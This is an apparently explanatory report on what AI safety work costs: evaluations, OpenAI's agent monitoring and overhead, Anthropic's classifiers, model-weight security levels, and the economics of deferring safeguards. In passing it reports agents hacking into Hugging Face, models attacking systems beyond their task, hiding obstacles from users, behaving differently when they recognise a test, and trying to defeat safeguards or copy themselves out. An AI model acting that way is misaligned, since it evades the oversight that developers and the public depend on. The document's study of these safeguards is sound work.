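The safety shares that Anthropic and OpenAI have reported combine kinds of work with very different costs. Running a model once through a public benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, can cost a few hundred dollars. Monitoring a large developer's agents could plausibly cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

### Preparing an evaluation

An evaluation starts with writing the tasks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists the failures that the company tests its GPT-6.2 models for, including attacking systems outside their assigned task, hiding obstacles from users and carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. Each test needs a setting where the model could misbehave and a clear criterion for deciding whether it did.

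Language models can write some evaluation tasks cheaply. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents reason about what others know, used a model to propose tasks and several automatic checks to filter them. Each draft cost $0.74, but only about one in 13 passed, so each accepted task cost $9.70. At that price, 300 tasks would cost less than $3,000.

Tasks about pathogens or hacking computer networks are likely to cost far more, because a specialist who knows which steps are difficult and what counts as real progress has to write them. As an invented example, if a specialist charged $150 an hour and spent a 40-hour week on each task, each would cost $6,000, about 600 times as much as an automatically written one. A gap that large could lead a developer to prefer tests that a model can write.

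Evaluation tasks can stop being useful before models solve all of them. As OpenAI explains, a setting that looked realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Developers therefore have to keep paying for more realistic tasks. They may also discover too late that a test was missing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff access to a model that could work for long periods. The model failed in ways that the pre-release tests did not capture. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use.

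Agents then need an environment in which to attempt the tasks. For academic benchmarks this can be cheap, though it can still cost more than the model fees. *ResearchGym* (2026), which has agents do AI research, puts a full run at a little over $300 in model fees and about $360 for the graphics processor that runs the agents' experiments.

A developer testing whether a model can hack needs much stronger isolation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes what the company was building after its agents hacked into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI now requires stronger barriers around any job that runs code written by a model, and it separates risky jobs from the internet and from each other so that breaking into one does not by itself give access to the rest. The company wrote that this had caused "great cost and delays to frontier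 research", but gave no figure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports an estimate by outside experts that OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million of compute to investigate the incident. That estimate excludes the engineers' time and the cost of building the new environments.

### Running the tests

Short tests cost very little. Tasks in *DecisionBench* (2026) cost 7 to 21 cents on average, and most took agents between 20 seconds and three and a half minutes. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of evaluating one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800. Some tests that need more steps each cost more than that. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports a cost of over $2,200 for one pass through a single software-engineering benchmark with the most expensive of three models.

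Evaluation costs rise steeply with longer tasks and stronger models. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) estimates that a full run costs $285 with Hunyuan hy4 and $30,581 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Hunyuan hy4 took an average of 103 minutes and cost $3.71 per task. That implies about 77 tasks in a full run, so Astra cost nearly $400 per task. With Hunyuan hy4, the cheaper model, these longer tasks cost about 18 times as much as the most expensive tasks in *DecisionBench*, and switching to Astra multiplied the cost by a further factor of more than 100.

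Ordinary customers can avoid much of this cost by choosing a slightly weaker model. On the long research tasks in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.790 at $89.90 a task, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50. A developer running a safety evaluation can't switch models this way, because it has to test the model it intends to release, with enough computing power to show what that model can do.

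One reason long tasks are expensive is that an agent rereads its earlier work as it goes. Suppose each step adds k tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and the model rereads everything at every step. After n steps it has read this many tokens:

k + 2k + … + nk = k × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2

An agent that takes ten times as many steps has to read roughly a hundred times as much text, because it rereads its history at each step. Developers reduce this by storing intermediate results and having agents summarise their earlier work, but long histories are still expensive. Hunyuan hy4 used about 56,000 tokens per model call, probably far more than one new step would add.

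Failure is also more expensive on long tasks, because an agent that can't find a solution may keep trying until its time runs out. Astra spent an average of $664 on each task it never solved and $101 on each task it solved. Across all the models in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, unsolved tasks took between 83% and 99% of spending. *EarlyEval* proposes predicting from an agent's early behaviour whether it will succeed, then stopping the run once the prediction is certain enough. Stopping early makes sense for ranking products but is riskier in a safety test, where a rare success after many hours may be the most important result. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, even unsuccessful runs kept making progress for hours.

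Evaluators also have to repeat tests because agents can behave differently from one attempt to the next. If a model can complete a dangerous task in 10% of attempts, a single attempt has a 90% chance of missing this. The chance of seeing at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which reaches 90% at 22 attempts. Running Astra through the full long-task benchmark 22 times would cost about $670,000, or about $2.7 million for four versions of the model.

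These estimates use list prices, but a developer testing its own model pays only for the computing power. Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. At that ratio, the $2.7 million programme would cost roughly $400,000 to run. When customers want more capacity than a developer has, as Anthropic's did, each test also uses chips that could have served paying customers. The list price is then a reasonable estimate of the revenue the developer gives up.

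### Graders, outside testers and delay

Grading costs little when a model can do it. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays past news events and has agents forecast what happened next, used a cheap model to check over 10,000 answers for less than $50. Each simulation cost about $50 to $150 with less expensive models, and frontier models could cost far more.

Evaluations need human graders when the correct answer is disputed or a mistake could be dangerous. Grading 500 records of an agent's work would cost $37,500 if experts paid $150 an hour spent half an hour on each. That is a small sum for a frontier developer, but finding qualified people can be harder than paying them. Few experts in weapons biology are free at short notice, and some may need security clearance.

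Testers who try to break a safeguard need much more time. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested four successive versions of a filter that blocks help with weapons. Testers sent about 1.7 million queries across the four versions and spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final one, which would cost about $260,000 at $150 an hour. The company HackerOne helped run the programme, and the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and the non-profit FAR.AI also tested some versions. A public body may pay for its own testing, but the developer still has to arrange access and answer its questions.

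Delay could easily cost more than all of these steps. Developers can run many short tasks in parallel, but adding chips won't shorten a test that requires an agent to work for three days. If someone finds a fault in the task and has to run it twice more, the test takes nine days. Developers can avoid some of the wait by testing earlier versions of the model during training, though the final version still needs its own checks.

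Delaying a model's release for testing can forgo more revenue than the testing itself costs, which tempts developers to shorten it. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. If a new model would raise revenue by 5%, each day's delay would forgo about $9 million, before subtracting the cost of serving customers. A two-week delay would forgo about $130 million, nearly 50 times the cost of the repeated benchmark runs at list prices. The 5% is an assumption, but even if the increase were 0.5%, a two-week delay would forgo more than those runs cost.

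In the summer of 2026, OpenAI delayed training as well as model releases. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its test environments and monitoring. It kept a larger training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Only part of these delays can be attributed to evaluation, since the company was also repairing its security.

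### How OpenAI monitors its agents

Monitoring starts with a record of what an agent did. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system with several automated layers followed by human responders. The system examines the reasoning a model writes before acting, the tools it uses and the order of events, and looks for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

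The cheapest layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it works. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that they are meant to catch as many problems as possible, even if that means more false alarms. A separate reviewer model reads the recent conversation, reasoning and tool use in the cases the probes flag and in a random 5% of the rest. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code in an isolated environment to check the evidence.

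Sending only some activity to the reviewer can save a great deal of compute. Suppose the reviewer needs 10% as much compute as the agent it is reading. Reviewing everything would then add 10% to the compute used. If probes flagged 5% of activity, and the reviewer read that plus a random 5% of the rest, it would read just under a tenth of the total and add only about 1%. However, OpenAI sends its most advanced training runs and the internal traffic of Codex, its coding agent, straight to the reviewer, so it forgoes this saving on some of the work that worries it most.

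Monitoring requires people to be available to respond to alerts. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, the most serious alerts go to its safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that during an incident in September, the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Responding that fast requires someone to be on call at all hours. Covering the 168 hours in a week with one person on duty takes at least four full-time employees, before allowing for holidays or illness.

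Monitoring is also harder when customers pay for OpenAI's service on condition that it keeps none of their data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing safety systems for these customers check each interaction separately, while some serious risks show up only across several. Its proposed solution can examine more context without letting staff read it. According to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, the system can then discard the content and keep only limited signals of abuse. OpenAI must process more text and maintain special storage to do this, so privacy can add to the cost of monitoring.

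### What the 20% overhead means

The 20% overhead in OpenAI's post of 18 August applies only to the work being monitored, and it varies substantially between workloads. To find the effect on the company's total compute, multiply the overhead by the share of compute it covers:

increase in total compute = share covered × overhead

If monitoring covered 30% of all compute, a 20% overhead would raise total compute by 6%, and monitoring would make up 5.7% of the new total. If OpenAI couldn't obtain more chips, it would have to reduce all its other work by about 5.7% to make room.

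eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the overhead as dedicating a fifth of a computing cluster to monitoring, which is too high. Even if a cluster did nothing but work that needed monitoring, the monitors would use 20 units out of 120, or a sixth.

OpenAI's post doesn't give the share of its compute that monitoring covers. At 10% coverage, total compute would rise by 2%, and at 60% it would rise by 12%. The 20% overhead is an estimate for inference compute. In reinforcement learning, a developer uses inference compute to generate a model's attempts, then additional compute to adjust its weights. If generating attempts took 70% of a run's compute, monitoring would add only 14% to the run's total compute.

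Monitoring can cost far more than running tests, even if it adds only a few per cent to a developer's computing bill. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, mostly for computing power. Had it monitored 30% of that computing at a 20% overhead, the extra cost would have been about $1 billion. This is a hypothetical calculation, not an estimate of OpenAI's actual spending.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. In August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. For Astra, monitoring covered all internal use with tools. By late October, the company also monitored all internal Codex traffic and most work involving models it considered more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company extended monitoring to customers'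 use of Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost". Total monitoring costs could therefore keep rising even if engineers made each check cheaper.

OpenAI has said that it won't bill customers for the new monitoring, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). The 18 August post does not mention customers' bills. eWeek attributes the commitment to a spokesperson, who told The Register that OpenAI would not pass the costs on directly. OpenAI could keep this commitment by accepting lower profits or slower research. The commitment gives customers limited protection, though, because OpenAI could also raise its general prices without adding a monitoring charge. OpenAI made the statement before it released Astra with monitoring of customers' tool use, and the statement may not have covered that expense.

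### How classifiers became cheaper

Anthropic has shown that the cost of a safeguard can fall quickly. Its constitutional classifiers screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial conversations generated from written rules about what Claude should and should not help with.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated that the first version of its classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to serve the model. The researchers had already reduced this overhead by basing the classifiers on a smaller version of Claude. They calculated the figure from a random sample of customers' queries and assumed an efficient implementation.

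Cunningham and colleagues set out to make the filter more reliable while using less compute. Their first change, having a larger classifier read the answer together with the question, raised compute by half. They then used a small classifier to screen everything and sent only about 10% of conversations to a larger one. The final version replaced the small classifier with a probe that reads calculations Claude has already made while answering. The table gives the paper's comparison and converts it into overhead for the served model, assuming the previous generation's overhead was still 23.7%.

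| Version | Compute, with the previous generation as 100 | Approximate overhead for the served model |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 23.7% |
| One larger classifier reads questions and answers together | 150 | 36% |
| Small classifier screens, larger one checks | 27.8 | 6.6% |
| Probe screens, larger classifier checks | 3.5 | 0.8% |

The small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one, so screening everything with it and sending 10% onwards cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as using the large classifier throughout. The probe costs almost nothing and sent about 5.5% onwards, which reduced the cost to about 0.055 times that of the large classifier. That is roughly an eightfold reduction, as Cunningham and colleagues report.

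The often-quoted overhead of about 1% comes from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which reports it for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The paper itself compares each new system with the previous one. The 1% agrees with the figure converted from those comparisons, but the percentage will vary by model. A filter that costs $1 for every $100 of work by an expensive model would add 5% if a cheaper model did the same work for $20.

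The improvement also cut the share of harmless requests that the filter refused from 0.38% to 0.05%. Each wrongly refused request can lose a developer some goodwill, or even a customer, but compute spending doesn't include these losses.

OpenAI's overhead might fall too, since its system also uses probes and sends suspicious cases to more expensive models. But a similar drop, from 20% to about 1%, seems much less certain. Anthropic's classifiers are meant to detect help with a specified set of weapons, while OpenAI's monitors are meant to detect many kinds of misbehaviour, including kinds nobody has seen before. Diario TI notes that OpenAI is still studying whether probes can detect unfamiliar misbehaviour. Until OpenAI knows, relying on probes alone would save money but carry an unknown risk.

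### Fixed and running costs

A developer's yearly spending on evaluation and monitoring has roughly three parts:

yearly cost = fixed systems + (models tested × cost per model) + (compute spending × share covered × overhead)

Because monitoring grows with use, it can become the largest of the three at a company whose compute spending is growing several-fold a year.

| Item | When the developer pays | Scope for later cuts |
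|---|---|---|
| Isolated environments and emergency controls | Mostly at the start, then for maintenance | Small, because unused or outdated protections still need maintenance if agents depend on them |
| Test tasks | For each new generation of models | Some, by having models write drafts |
| Test runs and grading | For each model version | Large per task, but longer tasks may cancel the saving |
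| Monitoring compute | With every monitored workload | Large, through cheaper classifiers |
| Human responders | Every hour, including quiet ones | Small once the team covers every shift |

OpenAI's Control Room is an example of a mostly fixed cost. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes it as a central system that can halt any connected research job within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. Every research job that runs agents must have an approved safety case and check in with the system before a model can continue. If Control Room fails, the models stop responding to research jobs. This protects against agents running without supervision, but OpenAI must keep the system reliable or lose research time.

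Monitoring compute is the easiest cost to cut later, because engineers can switch to a cheaper reviewer or review less of the activity without rebuilding the rest of the system. Some cuts make monitoring more efficient, as Anthropic's did, and others remove protection, but both would appear as the same saving in a company's accounts.

Isolation is much harder to add after work has started. Eleven days after OpenAI decided that Astra needed its strictest controls, a significant number of Astra jobs were still on hold while engineers moved them to more secure environments.

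## What it costs to secure model weights, and how long it takes

The strongest protections for model weights depend on chips and buildings that developers must order years in advance. Hardly anyone has published what these protections cost. For the highest level of protection, the public record contains one rough estimate of the total cost, several designs, and a target date of 2028 or 2029.

### Why thieves want weights

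Running a stolen frontier model costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Generating a thousand tokens with a finished model cost less than half a cent.

A thief also avoids paying for the research behind the model. At OpenAI in 2024, final training runs took about a tenth of R&D compute. At that ratio, weights that cost $100 million to train might have required another $900 million of experiments and discarded models. After a leak, the developer can't recall the copies or monitor how people use them. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

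Weights are easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that nobody can memorise a file of several terabytes, and that moving one out of a data centre unnoticed is difficult. Research methods are much harder to contain. A July 2026 RAND report describes them as scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise. A developer could therefore protect its weights perfectly and still lose the knowledge needed to build the next model.

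### Where weights are exposed

In a training cluster, the weights are spread over thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. The chips have to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, so encrypting the stored file isn't enough. Researchers also make copies to adjust and test the model, and a thief can target whichever copy is least protected.

Inference servers are vulnerable for a different reason, because customers need to reach them over the internet at all hours. RAND judged in 2024 that standard industry methods and off-the-shelf products could not defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

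Attackers can also target employees by stealing their passwords, bribing them or threatening them. The break-in at the password manager LastPass began when attackers exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.

Suppliers include cloud companies, contractors and the makers of chips, cables and cooling equipment. In April 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. The incident shows how people can use a supplier's access to get around a developer's restrictions, although using a model is not the same as copying its weights. Anthropic also rents computing capacity from SpaceX, so its security may depend partly on guards and technicians it doesn't employ.

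RAND lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories. Eight of the methods are probably beyond criminals and insiders but feasible for states. Stronger protection against one method often does nothing against another. For example, better encryption won't stop a bribed employee who is authorised to use the key.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed about 30 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, then listed the minimum measures that each of its five security levels would probably require.

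| Level | Attacks it should stop | Typical measures | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multi-factor login, access logs, ordinary cloud security | None specified |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professional hackers | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of copies, outside security reviews | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Dedicated machines, software that makes copying difficult, approval by several people | Two |
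| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during computation, bans on personal devices nearby | Four |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated networks, supervision of everyone with access, verified hardware | Eight |

Each security level includes the measures of the levels below it. Cost and effort rise steeply with each level, though RAND gives no prices. At SL3 a developer can rely on software for much of its protection, but from SL4 it has to build the critical restrictions into hardware, which may change how it sets up its data centres.

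RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. It also warned that some of the work could take years, so a developer that needs to move up several levels within a few years would have to start on the slowest SL5 measures before it finished the lower levels.

The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the top of the scale. Some thought that RAND's SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The extra money for SL5 buys much more security only if both groups are wrong and states can defeat SL3 but not a much stronger system.

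### Chips and buildings for SL5

The most detailed design for the top level is the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data centre companies. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft concentrates on requirements that developers can't meet quickly once the need becomes urgent.

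The weights would sit in enclaves inside a network with no outside connection. A physical limit on outgoing data would slow down any theft that got past the other defences:

time to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ permitted outgoing rate

If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, an ordinary 10-gigabit-per-second link could carry them out in about 27 minutes. Limiting outgoing data to 1 megabyte per second would stretch that to 23 days, giving the developer time to notice, while still letting out about 250,000 tokens of text every second. Some of RAND's specialists thought this measure extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

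The draft also requires AI chips that protect the weights even when an attacker controls the computer around them. Thiergart and colleagues found that current commercial chips do not meet this requirement. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, depend on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and chipmakers' security plans generally exclude physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so developers have to request them while chipmakers are still designing the chips.

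The buildings would follow US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling would form a continuous barrier, with shielding to stop anyone outside from picking up electromagnetic signals. The rules ban wireless devices and allow windows only where safety codes require them. Guards would have to respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the material is stored. Most of these requirements affect the choice of site and the layout, so a developer has to decide on them before construction starts.

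Thiergart said in a May 2025 talk (*Security*, 2025) that the task force wanted to give US developers the option of SL5 within three years. The March 2026 draft gives 2028 or 2029 as the date. A system ready in 2029 would miss the original aim by at least half a year.

A simpler kind of facility, which only runs finished models, could come sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents an SL5 design for such facilities and concludes that developers could build them today with proven technology. The design sends data through devices that physically allow it to travel in only one direction. Comer and Young's presentation *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026) argues that adding controls to a general-purpose facility has limited potential, and proposes a purpose-built one with fixed software, no networking and very few people on site.

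These inference facilities are consistent with RAND's pessimism in 2024, because they do much less than a commercial data centre. Their limited connections and fixed software would suit a government agency or an emergency service better than a business with millions of users. They also exclude training and research, where staff constantly change the code that handles the weights.

### The price in dollars

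*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives the only overall cost figure. In it, Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes that the US government build full-scale SL5 facilities with private partners. He writes that this would take "tens of billions" of dollars but gives no breakdown.

That total probably overstates the extra cost of security, because it may well include chips, power equipment and buildings that a developer would have bought anyway. As a hypothetical example, if a secure facility cost $30 billion and an ordinary one of the same size cost $25 billion, the security would cost $5 billion. No public estimate separates the cost of security from the cost of the rest of the facility for a real project. Nevo suggests building small pilot facilities first, which would show how large the difference is before anyone commits to the full amount.

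Security can also delay a data centre's opening. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, or more than 5% of its total value. If the loss grows in proportion to size, a year's delay at a one-gigawatt site would cost more than $5 billion. A developer that plans security from the start can do much of the work alongside the rest of the design. IAPS concludes that this is simpler and cheaper than modifying a finished building, and that some features can't be added later.

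Nobody has published comparable figures for SL3 or SL4, but staff costs can be roughly estimated. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic said it expected its security standard to require roughly 5% to 10% of employees to work on security and related tasks. Anthropic had 5,300 employees in September 2026, so that would be 265 to 530 people. At an assumed $1 million each per year, they would cost $265 million to $530 million annually, or less than 1% of the company's annual spending of about $70 billion. Part of that money would pay for ordinary cybersecurity, and the estimate leaves out equipment and buildings.

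### Costs that no invoice shows

Security also slows research. Under the SL5 draft, nobody could write and run code interactively inside the enclave that holds the weights. Researchers would have to test each program and have it cryptographically signed before it entered. Interpretability research would be slowed especially, because it requires direct access to the weights and often involves trying many small changes.

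Nobody has measured the delay, but even a small one would be expensive. If a third of a developer's research needs direct access to weights, and the new rules make that third 15% less productive, research as a whole becomes 5% less productive. Anthropic reportedly spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, so a 5% loss would cost about $490 million in six months. That is more than the security staff in the earlier calculation would cost over the same period, and it would appear in the accounts as ordinary research spending.

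Fewer people would be able to work with the weights. Some of RAND's specialists thought weights could be secure only if the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests giving most researchers a restricted interface that answers their queries without exposing the full weight file. The interface would take time to build, but many researchers could then work much as before.

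The most restricted areas of an SL5 facility would need at least two cleared people present at all times, which would take more than eight full-time employees. Visitors and repair staff without the highest clearance would need an escort, so even routine maintenance would take up the time of cleared staff, who are scarce.

Restrictions on outgoing data could also change how developers train models. Some training methods spread the work over several data centres, which have to exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limits might make such training infeasible. They suggest that couriers could instead carry encrypted drives between sites once a day, but call the idea speculative. A developer without one site large enough for its next model might have to choose between a smaller model and weaker security.

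Finally, security teams have to stop machines to investigate them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that the value of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an attack. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost about $108 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, isolating a tenth of the machines for two days would idle about $22 million worth of computing capacity, which gives managers a reason to hope that an alert is false.

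### When a developer has to decide

A developer's spare time is the time until it needs a protection minus the protection's lead time:

spare time = months until the capability arrives − months needed to build the protection

If a protection takes 24 months to put in place and the capability that requires it is 12 months away, the developer should have decided on it a year ago. If it decides today, it can leave the weights underprotected for a year, hold the model back for a year, or find a weaker protection that takes less time.

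Developers don't know when a capability will arrive, and this uncertainty can make waiting look safer than it is. Suppose the capability is equally likely to arrive in 12, 24 or 36 months. If the developer starts a 24-month security project now, it is exposed for 12 months in the first case and not at all in the others, an average of 4 months. If it waits six months to start, it is exposed for 18 months, 6 months or not at all, and the average doubles to 8 months.

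The SL5 Task Force wants to shorten the last stage so that a developer can switch to SL5 within six months of choosing to. A developer that made this choice 12 months before a capability arrived would have six months to spare. This works only if the developer has already arranged the buildings, chips and vetted staff, which takes years.

Thiergart and colleagues designed the SL5 standard mainly for a developer approaching full automation of AI research, and they cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. Anthropic expects that this automation could arrive as soon as early 2027, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an article on the company's safety plans. If it did, and SL5 took until 2028 or 2029, the most valuable models would lack the intended protection for roughly one to three years. Anthropic considers early 2027 possible and is not firmly forecasting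 it, but developers have to plan for early dates because the security takes so long to build.

### What developers have promised and reached

*Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the security of frontier developers as broadly SL3. This is an outside judgement, and companies keep secret many of the details needed to check it. RAND's levels also depend on closing every route to the weights, so one neglected supplier could leave a company well below the level that most of its measures would meet.

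Anthropic has published the most about its plans. Its original *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, set out a standard called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is separate from RAND's scale. ASL-3 security was supposed to resist non-state attackers and provide some defence against states. Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against employees with access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic activated ASL-3 later that month.

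The change matters because those employees are in the best position to steal the weights, and RAND's specialists agreed that insiders were a significant risk. RAND includes insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop, so a company could meet the narrowed ASL-3 standard without reaching SL3. Anthropic made the change just before the standard applied, so it looks as though the company fitted the requirement to the security it had. Still, excluding a threat that a company can't yet handle is at least more honest than making a promise it expects to break.

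Since February 2026 Anthropic has put its security plans in a separate roadmap, whose goals it describes as "not hard commitments", though it promises to grade its progress in public. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the policy now contains almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. The goals still seem to influence what the company does. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, it completed a programme of internal attacks on its safeguards on 6 October, almost three months ahead of its target date. However, that programme tested defences against misuse, not theft.

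Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that the company started two ambitious research projects by April 2026. One produced a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights, which helps to detect tampering but doesn't prevent copying. On 19 October, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres, as it expanded its own construction and its use of rented machines without a cloud provider's software layer. Anthropic leaves some details out of the public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, and shares the full version with its board and all full-time employees. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the new goals came early enough to influence buildings already under construction.

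Nevo criticises Google DeepMind and OpenAI for promising too little security. Under version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 isn't meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. The company has since replaced version 2.0 with version 3.0. Nevo found no commitment to specific security measures in OpenAI's framework, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

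OpenAI's practice has changed more visibly than its framework. After the Hugging Face break-in, it set up more isolated environments to contain its own agents, and these should also help prevent theft. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against a model that tries to copy itself out to overlap substantially with defences against foreign states. OpenAI has not rated the new environments on RAND's scale.

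Meta and xAI have published frameworks too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares their policies with those of ten other companies and lists the security of model weights as a common element. A section on security doesn't show which attackers a company could stop. Meta has also released the weights of some of its models publicly, and RAND notes that there is no point in guarding copies of those.

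### Spending early or waiting

Nevo argues for creating the option of SL5 now and deciding later whether to use it. The early steps would include hardware research, better ways to check software for flaws, and a study of whether existing buildings could be converted. These steps wouldn't slow down researchers, who wouldn't have to work under SL5 rules until a model needed that level of security. A company that skipped them couldn't catch up later by spending more, because money can't shorten a chip's design cycle by much.

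There are also good reasons to wait. Developers replace AI chips every few years, so a facility designed around today's hardware could be outdated before anyone needs SL5. Parts of the standard depend on research that may not succeed. For example, Thiergart and colleagues want developers to screen all incoming data for hidden attacks on their models, but acknowledge that today's best methods don't work against sophisticated attackers. Stolen weights also lose value as better models appear, and spies who can't get the weights might still learn the research methods behind them.

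These arguments are much stronger against building and running a full SL5 facility now than against preparing for one. A developer can ask chipmakers for security features, choose sites with room for guarded perimeters and build restricted interfaces for its researchers at a small fraction of the cost of a data centre. It would lose little if SL5 turned out to be unnecessary. It can delay the restrictions that slow down research until a model is valuable or dangerous enough to justify them.

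No company can do all of this work alone. Thiergart and colleagues call their system for vetting staff the best private approximation of government clearances, but leave open whether it would be good enough against a state. Anthropic gives similar reasons for not committing to the highest security levels by itself, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which cites RAND's conclusion that strong protection against states isn't currently possible. RAND reached that conclusion in 2024, and its newer design suggests that it no longer holds for facilities that only run finished models.

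Governments could help by vetting staff, sharing intelligence or setting a standard. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes draft guidance that the US standards agency NIST released in August, which could eventually give developers and their suppliers a common set of requirements. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of organising such efforts. They expect mandatory government standards to achieve the most security, including against attacks by states, but to cost the industry the most. They expect voluntary cooperation to cost the least, but to improve security only in particular areas and at participating companies.

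## Why a developer puts the spending off

A developer can accept that it will need a safeguard and still put off the spending until next year. Whether that makes sense depends on what else it could do with the money, how likely an accident is in the meantime, and who would pay for the damage. Competition affects the decision, but even a developer with no rivals would sometimes wait.

### What a year's delay is worth

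Suppose a safeguard costs K. A developer that builds it a year late still pays K, so it gains only a year's use of the money. If the best alternative use, such as experiments for the next model, earns an annual return of r, the gain is r × K.

The delay also leaves a year without protection. Let p be the extra probability of a serious accident during that year, and L the harm the accident would do. The developer bears only a share of this harm, s, through compensation, lost customers and repairs. The rest is an externality. A developer that considers only its own interests defers when

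r × K > p × s × L

Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million, and the developer can earn a 30% return by investing that money elsewhere while it waits. Suppose also that waiting adds a 2% chance of an accident that does $10 billion of harm. Waiting gains the developer $60 million but costs society an expected $200 million, a net loss of $140 million. The developer, however, weighs its $60 million only against its own share of the expected loss. If it bears 10% of the harm, that share is $20 million, and waiting leaves it with a net gain of $40 million. It defers whenever it bears less than 30% of the harm, because 30% of the $200 million expected loss is $60 million.

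These numbers are invented, and the break-even share depends heavily on the risk and the return. In the table, the cost stays at $200 million and the harm at $10 billion.

| Extra chance of an accident | Break-even share at a 15% return | At a 30% return | At a 60% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 60% | 120% | 240% |
| 1% | 30% | 60% | 120% |
| 2% | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| 5% | 6% | 12% | 24% |

Where the break-even share is above 100%, a developer that paid for all the harm would still wait, and would be right to, so deferral is not proof of carelessness. The table also shows that fast growth encourages delay, because a developer that can earn 60% on its next experiment would have to bear twice as much of the harm before it would build the safeguard.

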